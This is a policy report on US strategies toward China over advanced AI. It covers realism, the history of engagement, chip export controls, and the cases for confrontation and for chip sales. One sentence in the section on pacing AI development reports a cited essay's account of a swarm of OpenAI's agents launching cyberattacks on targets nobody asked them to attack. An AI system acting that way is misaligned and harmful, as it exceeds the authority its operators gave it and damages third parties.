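# Confrontation, Engagement or Accommodation: US Approaches to China and Advanced AI

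## Background: US policy toward China and what advanced AI depends on

The United States and China have the world's largest economies, and their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. From the 1970s until 2017, US administrations of both parties traded with China and helped it join international institutions. Since then, they have treated China as their main rival. Advanced AI has become central to the rivalry because US officials expect it to bring military and economic power, and because the technology depends on a few goods that the United States and its allies largely control.

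American policymakers and scholars propose three broad ways of dealing with China. Confrontation means treating China as an adversary, trying to outpace it and denying it key technology, even if this does serious economic and diplomatic harm. Engagement means continuing to trade and negotiate with China, expecting that mutual dependence or agreed rules will serve American interests. Accommodation, short for realist accommodation, means accepting China as a lasting great power and adjusting American aims to avoid war, without expecting China to liberalise.

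The approaches differ in how they answer three questions, all of which recur in Brookings' *Questioning the presumption of a US “consensus” on China policy*. The essay disputes the common view that Washington has settled on an approach to China.

| | Confrontation | Engagement | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does China want? | To displace the United States, in Asia and then more widely | Wealth and influence, partly within existing rules; its aims respond to incentives | Security and a regional role that matches its power |
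| Can its rise be slowed? | Yes, at least in the technologies that matter most | Not by much at a bearable price, though its conduct can change | No; the United States must plan for an equal |
| What should the United States give up? | Trade, profits and easier diplomacy | Some of its lead and freedom of action, in return for trade or for rules that bind both | Some commitments and ambitions in Asia |

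The answer to one question limits the answers to the others. Someone who believes that China wants to be the world's preeminent power has reason to resist its influence almost everywhere, while someone who thinks it wants to be one leading power among several can resist it only in the places that matter. Even people who agree about China's aims may disagree about timing. Brookings notes that some analysts think Chinese power is near its peak and fear an attack on Taiwan this decade, before that power fades. Others expect it to keep growing and worry more about the long run.

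### From the opening to "strategic competition"

President Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 to gain a partner against the Soviet Union. From 1980 American presidents gave China "most favoured nation" status, the best available trade terms, one year at a time. The end of the Cold War removed the original reason for the partnership, but the trade continued. George H. W. Bush renewed the terms after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Bill Clinton accused Bush of "coddling" China, tried as president to tie trade to human rights, and then gave up. Congress made the trade terms permanent in 2000, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that administers the rules of world trade.

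China grew very fast. At the end of the Cold War, its output per person was one seventy-fifth of the American figure. By 2021 China was about 70 percent as wealthy as the United States, according to the political scientist John Mearsheimer in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), whereas the Soviet Union never quite reached 60 percent.

According to *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), US engagement with China rested on the assumptions that contact would make China more liberal and that shared long-term interests would lead to cooperation. The first Trump administration declared this approach a failure in its 2017 National Security Strategy, which also labelled China a "revisionist power", meaning a state that wants to overturn the existing order. In January 2018 the administration began a trade war, which *The End of Engagement* (McCourt 2020) treats as the main practical result of the new view.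 That same month the US Trade Representative stated that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry into the WTO, a remark that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) describes as extraordinary. Officials of both parties came to call the new policy "strategic competition". The Biden administration continued it, and in October 2022 restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

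### The dispute over whether engagement failed

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials who later served under Biden, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that trade and diplomacy had not opened China politically and economically as supporters expected. Their article became the standard argument that engagement had failed. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston responded to it and similar works in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (Johnston, 2019), which breaks the argument into two factual claims and an unstated counterfactual.

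One claim is that engagement tried to win China over to an American-led liberal order and failed. Johnston replies that no single order exists. China strongly supports the United Nations and the norm of state sovereignty, opposes international rules on political rights, and falls somewhere in between on trade. The trade figures he cites are mixed. China improved on five of 11 indicators of how easily goods cross the border between 2015 and 2017 and slipped on two. Barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and rose in ten, mostly by a little. Johnston also examines a list of aims that Clinton set out in 1997, covering security, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. He finds that China supports the relevant rules more than it did in 1997 in every area except human rights.

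Johnston disputes the other claim, that engagement aimed to make China democratic, by quoting officials of the time. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate in 1997 that progress on political rights would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China from Nixon's time to Clinton's, recalled that the policy aimed almost entirely at China's conduct abroad. Officials did predict that Chinese society would grow more liberal in its attitudes, and surveys of young, educated and internationally connected Chinese support this prediction to some degree.

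Statements by two presidents fit this defence poorly. Clinton said in early 1997, of the spread of liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable", and Johnston has to read this as a forecast of pressure on the regime, not of the regime's response. Mearsheimer cites George H. W. Bush, who called democratisation "inexorable" after Tiananmen. Mearsheimer also criticises officials for not planning for a China that became powerful and stayed authoritarian. On this view, engagement failed because it made China rich, and the criticism holds even if Johnston is right about the officials' motives.

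Johnston complains that critics never show that the United States would have done better without engagement. A China shut out of world markets might have armed faster, helped North Korea and Iran toward nuclear weapons, and pressed Taiwan harder. Mearsheimer does offer an alternative history, arguing that Washington could have imposed harsher trade terms in the 1990s and held back advanced technology while Chinese firms were still mostly copying it. He concedes that China would still have risen, though later and with less power. He does not work through the possibility that it would also have been more hostile, and there is no way to test what would have happened.

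The debate about past policy is therefore less useful for deciding present policy than its participants suggest. Mearsheimer himself thinks it is too late to do much about China's rise. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a 2022 reply in The National Interest to the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg, takes the opposite view, that engagement has not succeeded yet. Without a date by which it should succeed, no evidence could count against that claim.

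### Realism and the security dilemma

Mearsheimer bases his case against engagement on realism, a family of theories in which states must look after their own security, and so watch the balance of power, because there is no authority above them. Realists call this lack of a world government "anarchy", a term that does not imply disorder here.

A related idea is the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950 for the situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) gives new weapons, alerts and alliances as typical steps. Suppose a country installs missiles purely to deter an attack. Its neighbour cannot be sure of their purpose, so it installs some of its own. The first country now faces the threat it feared, and both have spent money to become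 less safe, though neither wanted to attack.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain when the security dilemma is more or less severe. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation is more likely when a betrayed player loses little, when the gains from working together are large, and when each player expects the other to cooperate. It is also more likely when defending is easier than attacking, since a state can then protect itself without threatening others.

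Realism on its own does not tell a government what to do about China, and two prominent realists have reached nearly opposite advice. Mearsheimer calls his version offensive realism. In Mearsheimer, *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he starts from five assumptions:

- States are the main actors, and nothing stands above them.
- Every state has some ability to attack others.
- No state can be sure of another's intentions, least of all its future ones.
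- Survival is every state's first goal.
- States choose their strategies fairly rationally.

A state in this position cannot call for help and cannot rule out an attack, so its safest course is to be much stronger than its neighbours. In practice, a great power tries to dominate its own region and to stop any other power from dominating another. The United States came to dominate the Western Hemisphere and then helped to defeat or contain Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer expects China to try to dominate Asia and the United States to try to prevent it, whatever government either country has. He recommends containment, which this report classes as confrontation, although he does not blame China and regards its ambitions as normal.

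Charles Glaser, a political scientist long at George Washington University, also assumes anarchy and rational states, but he thinks looking only at power is a grave mistake. In *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, he argues that a state should also weigh how easily it can defend itself and what it knows about its rival's motives. The Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States and China to conquer each other, even if one becomes much richer. Each can therefore stay secure while the other grows, so the security dilemma between them is mild and restraint carries little risk. Glaser goes further in *Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (2011), arguing that a state gains when its adversary feels safer, because a frightened adversary is more dangerous. On this view, the most likely causes of war are local disputes, above all over Taiwan. In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*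 (2015), he proposes removing these disputes through mutual concessions, including an end to the American commitment to defend Taiwan.

Glaser and Mearsheimer disagree partly about whether one state can learn another's motives. Glaser thinks it can, because a state that answers restraint with restraint gives some evidence that it wants only security. Mearsheimer replies that nobody knows who will lead a country in five years, let alone what they will want. That is a strong point against relying on trust, but it doesn't refute the argument that oceans and missiles keep the United States safe, since they protect it whoever governs in Beijing. They do much less for Japan or for Taiwan, which is about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. The choice between the two policies therefore depends heavily on how much the United States has at stake in Asia, which can't be derived from any theory of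 anarchy. Glaser grants that concessions would be dangerous if China meant to push the United States out of the region.

In his new book, Glaser still advises ending the US commitment to Taiwan, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025). Mearsheimer still argues that containing China is a strategic necessity in a 2026 interview, *The U.S. Must Prioritize Great Power Competition*.

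### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. To train one, developers start with a program that contains a vast set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They have it predict the next piece of text across a large part of everything people have written, and correct the parameters after each batch of errors. In further training, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and the developers' systems reward the attempts that work. Training can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for months.

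Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, which doesn't change its parameters. One answer takes very little computing, but serving hundreds of millions of users and running AI agents for long periods takes a great deal. The chips used for this need not all be in one place. A country short of compute, the processing power used for training and inference, may train weaker models, or train good ones but be unable to offer them widely. Training and inference overlap more than they used to, because a model in the later stages of training spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks.

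Advanced AI depends most on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used alongside them. Factories in Asia make over 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Greer (2025), *Obscurity by Design*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. These factories need machines that print circuits a few billionths of a metre across. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the type needed to make the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. The United States therefore has great influence over the supply of chips but shares control with allies, and the most important factories are close to China.

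The United States has less of an advantage in the other inputs. China generates more than twice as much electricity and adds generating capacity faster, while American data centres often wait years for a grid connection. Training data comes largely from the public internet, which no government can withhold. Skilled researchers can move between countries, and many in American laboratories grew up and studied in China. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, so the United States depends on China too. Mearsheimer recounts that when President Trump threatened very high tariffs in 2025, Beijing threatened to cut off those materials and Trump backed down.

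Governments act on this supply chain mainly through export controls, legal rules that forbid sending a product or technology abroad or require a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular sale. In the United States, an exporter of controlled chips applies to the Commerce Department, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Officials also set the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant can expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review approval is possible, so an administration can allow or block a trade without changing the list of controlled goods. American rules also cover some products made abroad with American technology, so Washington can restrict what a factory in Taiwan ships to China. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on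 technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which Mearsheimer named in 2014 as the likely model for policy toward China.

### How real people mix the approaches

Confrontation, engagement and accommodation are types of argument, and few people fully agree with any one of them. For a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, Tanner Greer read the public debate among Trump's supporters and held more than thirty off-the-record interviews with congressional aides, think-tank staff, and former and incoming officials. Greer found eight schools of thought among Republicans alone, but warns that they are "intellectual constructs" and not organised factions.

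Four of the schools concern security. Primacists would expand American military power and keep the whole alliance system. Crusaders see a contest between free and authoritarian government, in which no compromise with the Communist Party can last. Prioritizers doubt that the United States will ever be strong enough to make China submit, and would concentrate its forces on Asia to reach a stable détente. Culture Warriors regard the American establishment as the real opponent and want a more modest foreign policy. Crusaders fit confrontation well, but Prioritizers do not fit any one type, because they would arm against China as a confronter would, to reach a settlement an accommodationist could accept.

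The remaining schools differ on economic policy. Industrialists want the state to rebuild manufacturing in general, while Techno-nationalists want it to back a few advanced technologies. Trade Warriors rely on tariffs, and Dynamists rely on deregulation. A politician's position on economic policy does not predict their position on China. As senators, Marco Rubio and JD Vance were close allies on industrial policy but agreed much less on how to oppose Beijing. Opinions on chip export controls and the stakes of the AI race did not divide by school.

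Greer also found that his subjects disagreed on security mostly because they estimated American strength differently. They seldom debated China's intentions, and unless asked, hardly any brought up how Beijing would respond to a given policy. The study covers one party at the start of 2025, but that party has made US policy toward China since then.

Sorting people by their views on AI produces groups that, again, do not match these. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip less advanced than the company's best. In Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, the writer Robert Wright sorted the reactions into four schools. "Carefree accelerationists", among them David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, want AI to advance as fast as possible and favoured the sale. "China-hawk accelerationists" also want AI to advance that fast,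 but opposed the sale because they think the United States must win a race. People who worry about AI catastrophes mostly opposed it too, as did a mixed group of other China hawks.

Wright criticizes all four, and his labels reflect that, but the pattern he describes is useful. Sacks's group came to support trade with China without sharing any of Clinton's hopes for the country. Many of the people most afraid of AI supported confrontation over chips, although Wright thinks that addressing the dangers they fear would require close cooperation with Beijing. Wright's own proposal also mixes approaches. He would keep the chip controls for now and offer to relax them to the extent that China helps build international rules for AI.

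## The case for confrontation

The argument for confronting China over AI leads from a claim about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to a policy on chips. Few of its holders set it out in order, but their essays and testimony contain every step:

1. The CCP seeks primacy. It wants to replace the United States as the leading power and to weaken democracy abroad.
2. Advanced AI will decide which countries lead in military and economic power.
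3. The United States and its allies are ahead in AI, and their lead rests on scarce inputs, above all advanced chips, which China cannot yet make in large numbers.
4. Trade and talks with Beijing give that lead away.
5. The United States should therefore deny China those inputs and aim to win the contest.

### Victory as the aim

The best-known defenders of the first premise are Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), they wrote that the United States "shouldn't manage the competition with China; it should win it". They pointed to China's support for Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, to a nuclear arsenal that had more than doubled since 2020, and to the fastest build-up of conventional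 forces since the Second World War. They credited the Biden administration with stronger alliances and tighter limits on technology, but argued that it was wasting these gains for a short-term thaw.

Pottinger and Gallagher take the end of the Cold War as their model. In the 1970s the United States pursued détente, a policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through trade and arms control, while Moscow enlarged its arsenal and backed wars in Africa. Ronald Reagan applied pressure first and negotiated later, from a stronger position. They recommend the same order for China. They would raise defence spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or 5 percent, and add $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan. They would also revoke the permanent trade terms that Congress granted in 2000 and extend chip-style export bans to quantum computing and biotechnology. They accept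 that this would increase friction with Beijing. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024), they complained that the columnist Fareed Zakaria had listed the risks of opposing Beijing but left out the consequences of failing to.

### Why AI, and why chips

The 2024 essay barely mentioned AI, but AI was central to Pottinger's argument when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. Pottinger (2026) argued in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that whoever leads in AI will be able to lead in almost every other technology, and that the leader will be either America and its partners or "an axis of totalitarian regimes".

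Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this premise furthest in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, by about the end of the decade. Such systems would do research themselves and could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of only a couple of years in AI might leave rivals with weapons a generation behind. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with much better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. The leading country would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that free countries must build superintelligence first, because a dictator who had it could watch every citizen and would no longer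 depend on soldiers who might refuse orders. He also warned that China could catch up by stealing from poorly guarded American laboratories.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a shorter version of this argument at the hearing where Pottinger spoke. He said that because AI helps to improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

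Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this reasoning to chips in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If China obtains millions of advanced chips, he argues, both countries will have extremely capable AI, and Beijing may pull ahead by devoting more of it to military uses. If China doesn't obtain them, in his view, only the United States and its allies will have such systems for a while, and they may be able to make that lead last. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

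Pottinger's evidence that the chip gap is real comes mostly from China. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most. Tencent's chief scientist named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Pottinger also cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The gap in total output is even larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis that put Huawei's combined computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two percent in 2027.

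The fourth premise is that selling chips to China will not make it dependent on American technology, as some supporters of sales hope. Pottinger argues that Beijing has ruled this out. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that imports were meant to help the country catch up and would not weaken its determination to innovate independently. Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. On this evidence, China will build its own industry whether or not Nvidia sells to it, and sales only give it better AI in the meantime.

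The United States can also lose its advantages without selling anything. In its 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek, the Select Committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably copied American systems through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited that report to the committee in April 2026, at a hearing whose title referred to China's campaign to steal America's AI edge.

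This camp now directs much of its anger at Washington. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the House that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security. He then admitted that he had copied the passage word for word from the Trump administration, which had by then approved sales of the H200. Ten months later, Scissors and Wong (2026) made the same complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, writing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

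Some of the people who make this case have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for limits on the whole industry. Nvidia just as clearly stands to gain from the opposite policy. But Cass and others outside the AI companies also favour denying China chips, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

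### Obstructing China or accelerating America

A country can widen its lead by moving faster or by slowing its rival. In April 2025, the AI policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025) used this distinction to divide the national security hawks around Trump into two groups, "Accelerate America" and "Obstruct China".

The accelerators would start by speeding up permits and removing regulations. Under stronger measures, the armed forces would help develop advanced AI as well as use it, and at the extreme the government would run a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. The obstructors want export controls, government security tests of AI systems and secrecy about training methods. Some would announce thresholds for AI development and use sanctions or cyberattacks to punish a country that crossed them.

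Since 2022, US policy has sought both to promote American companies and to slow China down, according to The Cairo Review's critical account, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. But supporters of these two aims disagree in several areas. Security tests that obstructors favour can delay American releases. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may spread American technology, but Chinese companies can use it too. Exports to third countries caused a similar dispute in the Biden administration. According to Newsweek's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), a faction led by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to supply partners such as the United Arab Emirates with American AI so that China would not.

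Bill Drexel argued for acceleration in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He judged that China would agree to very little on autonomous weapons, genetic engineering or AI accidents. If two equal powers cannot agree on limits, each has reason to lower its standards to keep up. Drexel therefore considered even near-equality dangerous and called for "decisive technical superiority". He also advised American officials to say less abroad about AI's risks, because developing countries suspected that safety rules would hold them back.

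Which branch a person joins depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is in anyone's hands. Someone who mainly fears what Beijing would do with powerful AI can recommend maximum speed. Someone who also thinks American developers could lose control of their own systems sees no benefit in building such systems first. That person wants American companies to slow down, but the companies can do so without losing their lead only if China slows down too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build the next generation of AI), finds this reasoning behind the push for the strictest controls. If that process is dangerous enough to justify speed limits at home, the United States can accept them only while something else holds China back.

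Amodei has changed his position on the pace of AI development since 2024, but hardly changed his view of China. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. By September 2026, he no longer wanted to scale up quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asks the government to coordinate with Beijing on AI safety while keeping the export controls.

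People who fear AI disagree about what the United States should do. Aschenbrenner took the danger seriously too, but wanted the country to race ahead and use part of its lead to work on safety. Hausenloy's most extreme obstructors would instead give up American superintelligence in exchange for an agreement that inspectors could verify. Hausenloy counts them as hawks because they are so determined to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, but their approach would mean negotiating binding rules with Beijing, which is a form of engagement.

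### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion joins two policies, denying China the inputs and aiming for victory. The first needs much less support than the second.

Scholars disagree about whether the CCP seeks primacy. A 2025 study by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan in *International Security* reached conclusions that the Quincy Institute's *What Does China Want?* calls "notably less alarming" than usual. Doshi, Ghiselli and other specialists replied in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. One of their objections, as ChinaMed (2026) summarises it, is that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so counting mentions of the United States in Chinese texts misses much of the hostility. This shows a weakness in the method, but it doesn't show that China wants primacy.

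Some of the evidence for confrontation is thin, as a dispute over one sentence shows. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told Vladimir Putin that the two of them were driving changes unseen for a century. Pottinger and Gallagher treated this as an admission. Paul Heer, formerly the top East Asia analyst in US intelligence, argued in Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, *What Does America Want From China?*, that the English version came from a Russian translation of an offhand remark and was probably garbled. Pottinger and Gallagher replied under the same title that they had checked the recording and that the Mandarin matched. They appear to be right about the words, but a single remark to an ally is weak evidence of a plan for the world.

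*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection to Amodei, that repression at home does not make a country a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The objection is weaker against Pottinger and Gallagher, who rely mainly on what China does abroad.

The case for denial does not depend on the first premise. It requires only that the United States and China might fight, most plausibly over Taiwan, and that American chips would make China's forces more dangerous. Mearsheimer, for example, regards China's ambitions as normal for a great power and still wants to contain it. The premise is also not enough to justify the second policy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, wrote a book arguing that Beijing has a long-term strategy to displace the American-led order. He accepts most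 of what Pottinger and Gallagher say about Chinese aims but rejects victory as a goal.

The claim that AI will be decisive is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody could assume that the United States would still control it. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, now doubts that either country can get far enough ahead for AI to be decisive, because Chinese laboratories tend to trail by only months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He also relied on researchers' growing scepticism about AI that rapidly improves itself, but Amodei's account of the following summer counts against that part of his argument.

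Drexel still wants to stop American companies from helping China's AI industry, and his position is consistent. Pottinger compares selling H200s to selling China the quiet propulsion systems of American submarines. Almost everyone would refuse that sale, though no one thinks submarine engines decide which country leads the world. The case for denial therefore requires only that AI be important to military power, which few people dispute. The stronger claim, that AI will decide which country leads, affects how much harm a government should accept to enforce denial. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage within a few years should accept large losses in trade and serious Chinese retaliation, while one that expects a long contest among near-equals should accept much less.

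Denial depends most on the third premise. If China could make enough good chips, or did not need them, controls would only reduce American companies' sales. The premise's weak point is that Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones despite the chip gap. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, distillation, and remote access to chips in other countries' data centres. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, concludes that the task is mainly to avoid "squandering our advantage". Alternatively, chips may limit model quality less than hawks believe, in which case closing these leaks would achieve less than they hope.

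Trade and talks have different effects, although the fourth premise treats them together. Unlike a meeting, a chip sale directly transfers computing power. Doshi points out that the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, restricted American investment in China and imposed new tariffs while it stepped up diplomacy. Amodei, who wants strict controls, also welcomes the incident hotline that the White House agreed with Beijing in 2026. The case for withholding chips does not depend on the claim about talks being true.

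Without its contested claims, the case for confrontation is a modest argument that China is a possible enemy, that AI will help it fight, that it is short of chips, and that selling it chips relieves the shortage. Many people who reject Pottinger and Gallagher's strategy accept all four points. The argument for seeking victory depends on two further claims, that the United States cannot live safely beside a strong CCP and that pressure will make the party give way.

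### What victory would mean

Critics object that hawks never describe how the contest ends. The foreign policy scholar Zack Cooper wrote in *America Will Only Win When China's Regime Fails* that Washington had accepted competition without identifying a theory of victory. Ali Wyne argues in *Stop Trying to "Defeat" Russia and China* that there is no such theory, because democracies can only manage the threats that Russia and China pose.

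Pottinger and Gallagher describe their goal in two ways. In one passage, China's rulers "give up trying to prevail" over the United States and its friends, which the current leadership could in principle do. In another, the goal is a China "free from communist dictatorship", which could not happen under the current leadership. They deny that they want forcible regime change. Doshi replies that they have revived engagement's old hope of a more liberal China and expect toughness to achieve what trade did not. He adds that the fall of communism in Russia eventually led to Putin. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, both former State Department officials, argue in the same exchange that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it, and ask why leaders with nuclear weapons would simply surrender.

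The hawks have two main replies. The first is that their opponents have no end state either, since "managing competition" is a method rather than a goal. This is partly fair, because the aims Doshi lists, such as preventing any one power from dominating the Indo-Pacific and keeping America's technological lead, are conditions to maintain indefinitely. But an observer can check each year whether those conditions hold. Victory over the CCP has no set date, so its supporters can always say it hasn't happened yet, just as some defenders of engagement say about a more open China.

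The other reply is that weakness makes communist governments easier to live with. Pottinger and Gallagher take this idea from Richard Pipes, a historian and Reagan adviser, who held that only failure and worry about its ability to govern would make the Soviet Union less aggressive. On this view, Washington should stop helping the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and let the system's own faults weaken it. Washington does not need to overthrow the party. The Reagan Foundation's *Why We Are Losing How to Start Winning* adds that a CCP confident of matching American power will expand in peacetime, so the United States has to stay visibly stronger whatever its final goal.

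Pipes's theory relies heavily on one case, Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* notes that this policy brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983 and could succeed only with a Soviet leader like Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to dismantle much of his own system. Xi has made contempt for Gorbachev part of his politics. Pottinger and Gallagher know this and advise holding out for a different Chinese leader, but the United States would have no part in choosing one. An essay in American Affairs that also favours containing China acknowledges that Washington would have little influence over what followed if the CCP's ambitions failed.

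For hawks, AI makes another ending possible. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined democracies so far ahead that their adversaries would do better to stop competing and take a share of the benefits. China could accept such a bargain under its present government, but it would have little reason to unless the American lead were overwhelming. Unlike denial alone, this ending therefore requires the strong version of the second premise.

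In his 2026 testimony, Pottinger asks for less than either. He suggests letting China's rulers spend hundreds of billions of dollars "only to stay in second place". This aim is clear and measurable, but it has no end point, and it resembles the managed rivalry that he and Gallagher attacked two years earlier.

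## The case for engagement, through trade and through negotiation

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, also wants China to stay in second place, but he would keep it there by selling it chips. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Lutnick told CNBC that China could build its own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead and sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz reported. The "stack" is the chips plus the software, models and applications that run on them.

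Other writers favour engagement because they think the United States and China face the same dangers from AI and cannot manage them separately. This argument has little to do with the case for sales, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

### The dependence argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case at length in April 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed most of it. Huang's argument starts with software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company has refined for nearly two decades, with large libraries of ready-made code. A company that has built its systems on CUDA must rewrite and retune parts of those systems to switch to a rival's chips, and its engineers must learn new tools. Each purchase of Nvidia chips therefore makes the next one more likely.

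China's large number of AI developers, half of the world's total by Huang's estimate, adds to this advantage. They write tools and publish models that run best on whichever chips they use. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which users in India, Africa and the Middle East can download. Those users then have a reason to buy the chips that the models run best on, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's. That is why Huang said that a DeepSeek model coming out on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

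Sales to China also take demand away from Huawei. Designing a chip and preparing to make it is expensive, so a chipmaker needs many customers to pay for its next generation. The technology executive Alvin Graylin said in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that when Washington cut off such sales, Chinese officials rang his friends in the chip industry to offer money and customers. By his account, new rules then made data centres buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers, and companies whose products were three to five years behind suddenly had revenue to improve them.

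Finally, chip sales to China help fund research. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has written with Graylin, puts the cost of US controls to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects research budgets to suffer. This argument is weaker while shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory limit how many chips Nvidia can make, because Nvidia can usually sell the chips to other buyers instead.

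The plan can work only if the chips' performance falls within a narrow range. A chip worse than Huawei's best would find few buyers, and one as good as the newest American chips would give up the US lead. Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best". *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that David Sacks called the H20 "deprecated" and said that the United States should not sell China its latest chips but should take market share from Huawei. The range rises as Huawei improves, because Washington has to offer something better to keep its Chinese customers. Within five months of Lutnick's remark, Washington had agreed to sell the much stronger H200.

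Supporting engagement doesn't require goodwill toward China. Huang called the country an adversary, said "We want the United States to win", and promised American laboratories the first chance to buy each new chip. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, supported the 2025 sales on similar grounds. He wanted to hold back the most advanced products while keeping the Chinese "dependent on U.S. technology", according to an opinion piece in DC Journal. Both men favored continued trade, but as a way to secure the same American lead that Pottinger wants. The two camps disagree about whether chip sales lengthen or shorten that lead.

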